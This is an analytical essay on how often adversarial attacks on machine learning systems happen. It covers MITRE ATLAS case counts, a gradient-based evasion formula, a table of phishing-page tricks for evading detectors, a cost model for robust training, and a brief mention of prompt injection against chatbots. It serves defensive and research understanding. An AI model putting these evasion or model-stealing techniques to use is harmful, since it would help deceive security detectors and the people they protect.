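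Tidjon and Khomh ranked seven stages of a model's life by comparing them with the definitions of 12 ATLAS tactics and marking where each tactic could apply. Testing and inference each got 11 marks, training 10 and data collection seven. The ranking is based on these marks and doesn't depend on how many attacks took place.

The most common tactic was preparing an attack on a model, for example by training a surrogate. It occurred in 30 scenarios, including all 14 research papers, so its frequency partly reflects what researchers write about.

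### The size of ATLAS

According to MITRE (2021), ATLAS grew from 13 case studies at its launch to 15 in October 2021. Tidjon and Khomh used those 15. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) gives a total of 33 for September 2025, and Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 42 for that November. EC-Council, which trains and certifies security staff, gives 57 on an undated page.

These totals include exercises as well as incidents, so they are not counts of attacks in the wild. EC-Council nevertheless calls all 57 "real-world case studies", and CyberDefenders describes the case studies as "documented incidents". Researchers or companies' own testers carried out at least ten of the first 15 cases. Only the abuse of Tay and the Shanghai tax fraud clearly involved hostile intent.

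MITRE has made it easier to submit cases and now updates ATLAS every month. Either change alone could increase the number of recorded cases, so the catalogue's growth doesn't show that attacks have become more common.

### Simple methods

Much of the research on evasion uses gradients. The gradient shows how a small change in each part of an input would change the model's loss. In one well-known method, the attacker replaces an input x with

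x′ = x + ε × sign(∇<sub>x</sub>L)

where ∇<sub>x</sub>L is the gradient of the loss L, and ε is the size of the change. In a photograph, every pixel moves slightly in the direction that makes the model more wrong.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that criminals seldom compute gradients because cheaper tricks work. They quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that the expensive part is engineering a tool that produces many different attacks without recognisable traces, rather than the calculation itself.

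Their most direct evidence comes from a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and passed 9,174 that it could not classify confidently to human analysts. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they found 100 that someone might have altered to deceive the detector.

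| Trick | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images | 10 |
| Background patterns | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages used more than one trick. None of the tricks requires computing a gradient, and phishers have used some of them for decades against software that reads text in images.

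Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't rule out that attackers used gradients, since only the attacker knows how a page was made. They also looked only at pages about which the detector was uncertain. A very successful attack would make the detector confident that a page was harmless, so no analyst would see it. The sample is good evidence that simple tricks are common, but weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are rare.

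Their account of Facebook's defences against spam suggests why gradients may be of little use even to a skilled attacker. Facebook first checks whether a person or a program is acting, then whether the account is genuine, then whether it behaves like a normal user's. A model judges the content of a post only after these checks, although researchers usually attack this kind of model. A blocked spammer typically can't tell which check failed, and the same post may get a different response the next time. This makes it hard to learn from repeated queries, the method used in the attacks on Proofpoint and the translation services. The account is based on Facebook's own experience and doesn't give figures for how much spam each check stops.

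Apruzzese and colleagues also examined a 2021 contest in which entrants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded with every page, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners, two scientists from Kaspersky, had planned to train a surrogate model, but that would have taken too many queries, so they relied on their knowledge of how web pages work instead.

The two contestants who used the fewest queries took up to 42 days, whereas the person who used 608 queries finished in 12. The team that used 9,982 queries had probably automated the work and spent little effort on it. Researchers who measure effort only by the number of queries can therefore rank attacks in the wrong order. The contestants also had an advantage over most phishers because they could see the detectors' exact scores.

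Academic research has mostly studied other targets. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 89% considered only deep learning (models based on neural networks), 63% used images, and 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusions. Only 20% included experiments on real systems.

This bias helps to explain the result for CNNs. Tidjon and Khomh noticed that none of their scenarios involved boosted decision trees, although these were the most popular models in a 2021 survey of practitioners. They suggested that these models are hard to attack with gradients. If Apruzzese and colleagues are right, this difficulty explains researchers' choices better than criminals' choices.

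### Whether organisations need robust models

Raff, Benaroch and Farris argued in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025) that most organisations don't yet need robust models, meaning models that altered inputs can't easily fool. Training a robust model can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as training an ordinary one. Robust models are also usually less accurate on ordinary inputs, because they ignore clues that are useful but easy to fake, such as the game text that misled Cylance's classifier.

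Their cost model compares the expected cost of errors per prediction. Let A be the accuracy of the normal model, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs c<sub>n</sub>, and a successful attack costs c<sub>a</sub>. The model assumes that every attack on the normal model succeeds, while the robust model is wrong about attacks only as often as about other inputs:

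normal model: (1 − p)(1 − A)c<sub>n</sub> + p c<sub>a</sub>

robust model: (1 − p)(1 − A + z)c<sub>n</sub> + p(1 − A + z)c<sub>a</sub>

The two costs are equal when

z = pkA / (1 − p + pk), with k = c<sub>a</sub>/c<sub>n</sub>

(The corresponding formula in the paper lacks one z, but this doesn't affect its main example.) If attacks cost the same as ordinary errors, k is 1 and the formula becomes z = pA. With an accuracy of 95% and attacks making up 1% of inputs, a robust model is worthwhile only if its accuracy is at least 94.05%. Other values give very different answers:

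| Share of inputs that are attacks | Cost of an attack compared with an ordinary error | Lowest worthwhile accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | the same | 94.05% |
| 1% | 10 times | 86.3% |
| 1% | 100 times | 47.3% |
| 0.01% | the same | 94.99% |
| 0.01% | 100 times | 94.1% |

The extra cost of robust training raises the minimum cost per error at which the robust model is worth using. If D is that extra training cost per prediction and k is 1, the minimum is D/(pA − z). Suppose robust training costs an extra $1 million, the model makes 100 million predictions, and its accuracy falls by half a percentage point. D is then 1 cent, and the minimum is $0.01/0.0045, or about $2.22 per error. If accuracy falls by 0.95 percentage points or more, the robust model isn't worth using, however much an error costs.

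The conclusion depends on p, which can't be estimated from the public record. Raff and colleagues suggest that owners check a random sample of predictions by hand. If a sample of n inputs contains no attacks, the owner can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n, or 0.1% for a sample of 3,000. But if an attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, attacks on 0.1% of inputs would still justify giving up 8.6 percentage points of accuracy. The check also works only if the people doing it can recognise an attack.

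Raff and colleagues applied their reasoning to eight known cases, drawn mainly from ATLAS.

| Case | Their assessment |
|---|---|
| Cylance | A robust model was one of the few workable defences, because customers could examine the product |
| Proofpoint | The other parts of the filter kept the risk low |
| Translation services | Copying a full service would mean repeating the attack for more than 5,000 language pairs |
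| Shanghai tax platform | Fingerprints or registration in person would have helped more |
| Clearview AI | A robust model would have been a second line of defence after a security lapse |
| Bing's alleged copying of Google | Google suffered little or no lasting damage |
| Printed pattern on a hat, meant to prevent face recognition | The pattern would draw attention to the wearer |
| Sound that deceives a voice login | The attack seems to need a room of known size, and the service could accept only registered phones |

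Their assessment of the translation case is the least convincing. A thief may want only one language pair, such as Nepali to English. They also ask why anyone would steal a model instead of building one. Anthropic's allegations about the mass distillation of Claude, if true, suggest that copying may be a quicker way to catch up.

They rate poisoning as unrealistic for the average company and found no clear example of it. But they excluded cases that relied only on human effort, such as Tay, and cases without a second detailed source. They rate white-box attacks as impractical because anyone with complete knowledge of a model usually has easier ways to do harm. They acknowledge that the Cylance case is an exception, and the same exception applies to every vendor that installs its model on customers' computers.

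Raff and colleagues expect attacks on models to become the easiest way in as companies improve their ordinary security, so they advise companies to plan for robustness in the long term. They already recommend robustness for the riskiest models of governments, banks and companies whose models are built into other firms' products. Their formula uses a fixed p, but attackers respond to incentives, and criminals who ignore a model that sorts photographs may attack it once it approves payments.

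### The Clearview AI repository

An ordinary security fault can expose a machine learning system, as happened at the face recognition company Clearview AI. According to Raff and colleagues, a misconfigured web service let anyone obtain the company's code and training data. They classify this as a problem that an outsider reported and the owner fixed.

Raff and colleagues say only that someone with the code and the training data could have trained a close surrogate and used it to find pictures that would make the system miss a face or confuse two people. The case concerns a real service, but they give no evidence of hostile intent or harm.

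Tidjon and Khomh nevertheless list it as a white-box attack on both confidentiality and integrity. The only step in their table is gaining access, which supports calling it an attack on confidentiality but not on integrity, because nobody is known to have changed the system's outputs.

Raff and colleagues recommend keeping the original training data offline and using a marked copy for daily work, so that the owner can recognise stolen data if it turns up elsewhere. They also suggest that the service return only "match" or "no match". These measures limit the damage after a leak, but correct access settings would have prevented this one.

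### Attacks missing from the record

Apruzzese and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database, which held more than 1,600 reports in August 2022. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". Tidjon and Khomh's search for "attack" had returned 64. Neither search measures how often attacks occur, because "attack" also returned reports about drones and bank thefts, and the narrower terms miss reports that don't use researchers' vocabulary.

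An attack enters the public record only if the owner notices it, recognises the model's part in it, and lets someone publish it. Nobody knows how often each of these happens. If owners noticed 20% of attacks, recognised the model's part in 25% of those, and allowed 10% of the recognised attacks to be published, one attack in 200 would become public, and five recorded cases would correspond to about 1,000 attacks. If the rates were 80%, 80% and 50%, five cases would correspond to about 16 attacks.

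Vendors have good reasons not to publicize a successful evasion, since other criminals would learn that it works and customers might worry. Researchers and security companies, however, benefit from publicity. When Trend Micro announced that its own ATLAS case study had been accepted, it praised its "star team of expert researchers". The record therefore probably overrepresents ingenious demonstrations relative to crimes.

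This bias doesn't refute the argument of Apruzzese and colleagues, because the missing attacks may be mostly simple ones. One detector's log for a single month contained 100 web pages with evasive tricks, which is more than the total number of case studies in ATLAS. Few of those pages would be notable enough for a conference paper or a news story.

Some cases also look better supported than they are because databases and papers repeat entries from other databases. AVID repeats descriptions from ATLAS, and both Tidjon and Khomh and Raff and colleagues took cases from ATLAS. Errors can spread in the same way. Raff and colleagues, for example, repeat the doubtful claim that the Shanghai fraudsters obtained $77 million. A case that appears in four places may therefore have only one independent source.

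### Surveys and disclosure

Surveys could reveal attacks that companies have not disclosed, but the surveys that Apruzzese and colleagues summarise are mainly about attitudes and precautions. In Microsoft's 2020 survey of 28 companies, most participants did not know how to respond to attacks on models. They worried most about poisoning, which Raff and colleagues consider the least realistic threat. Only six of the companies were ready to assign staff to building robust models.

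In 2021 Boenisch and colleagues found that many developers had never thought about securing their models, and Sun and colleagues found that 41% of the mobile machine learning apps they studied left their models unprotected. In 2022 a third of the developers interviewed by Bieringer and colleagues felt insecure about attacks on machine learning. Practitioners generally responded "Why do so?" when Grosse and colleagues asked them about countermeasures.

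This lack of concern could mean that attacks are rare, but it could also keep them hidden, since developers who have never considered an attack are unlikely to look for one. In 2020 the research firm Gartner predicted that 30% of cyberattacks would use poisoned data, stolen models or deceptive inputs by 2022. Nothing in the records that Apruzzese and colleagues searched in 2022 supports so high a figure.

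These surveys are also a poor guide to 2026, because businesses have since adopted chatbots and AI agents on a large scale. Older estimates of how often people attack spam filters or image classifiers are little help in judging how often they attack these newer systems. MITRE's September 2025 update added techniques for attacking agents, and Cunningham describes new test scenarios based on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a chatbot reads.

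MITRE has also begun to publish rapid response reports on new incidents, but ATLAS still depends on voluntary contributions. Trend Micro hopes its case study will encourage others to share incidents anonymously. Victims can come forward more easily if they stay anonymous, but outsiders then find it harder to check their accounts, as with the Azure service that Microsoft did not name. Public vulnerability databases only partly make up for missing reports, because their treatment of the Proofpoint and Cylance flaws was inconsistent.

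An anonymous report would be more useful if it included how many attacks were attempted, how many succeeded, and how many inputs the system handled in the same period. Owners of similar systems could then estimate p without learning who the victim was.
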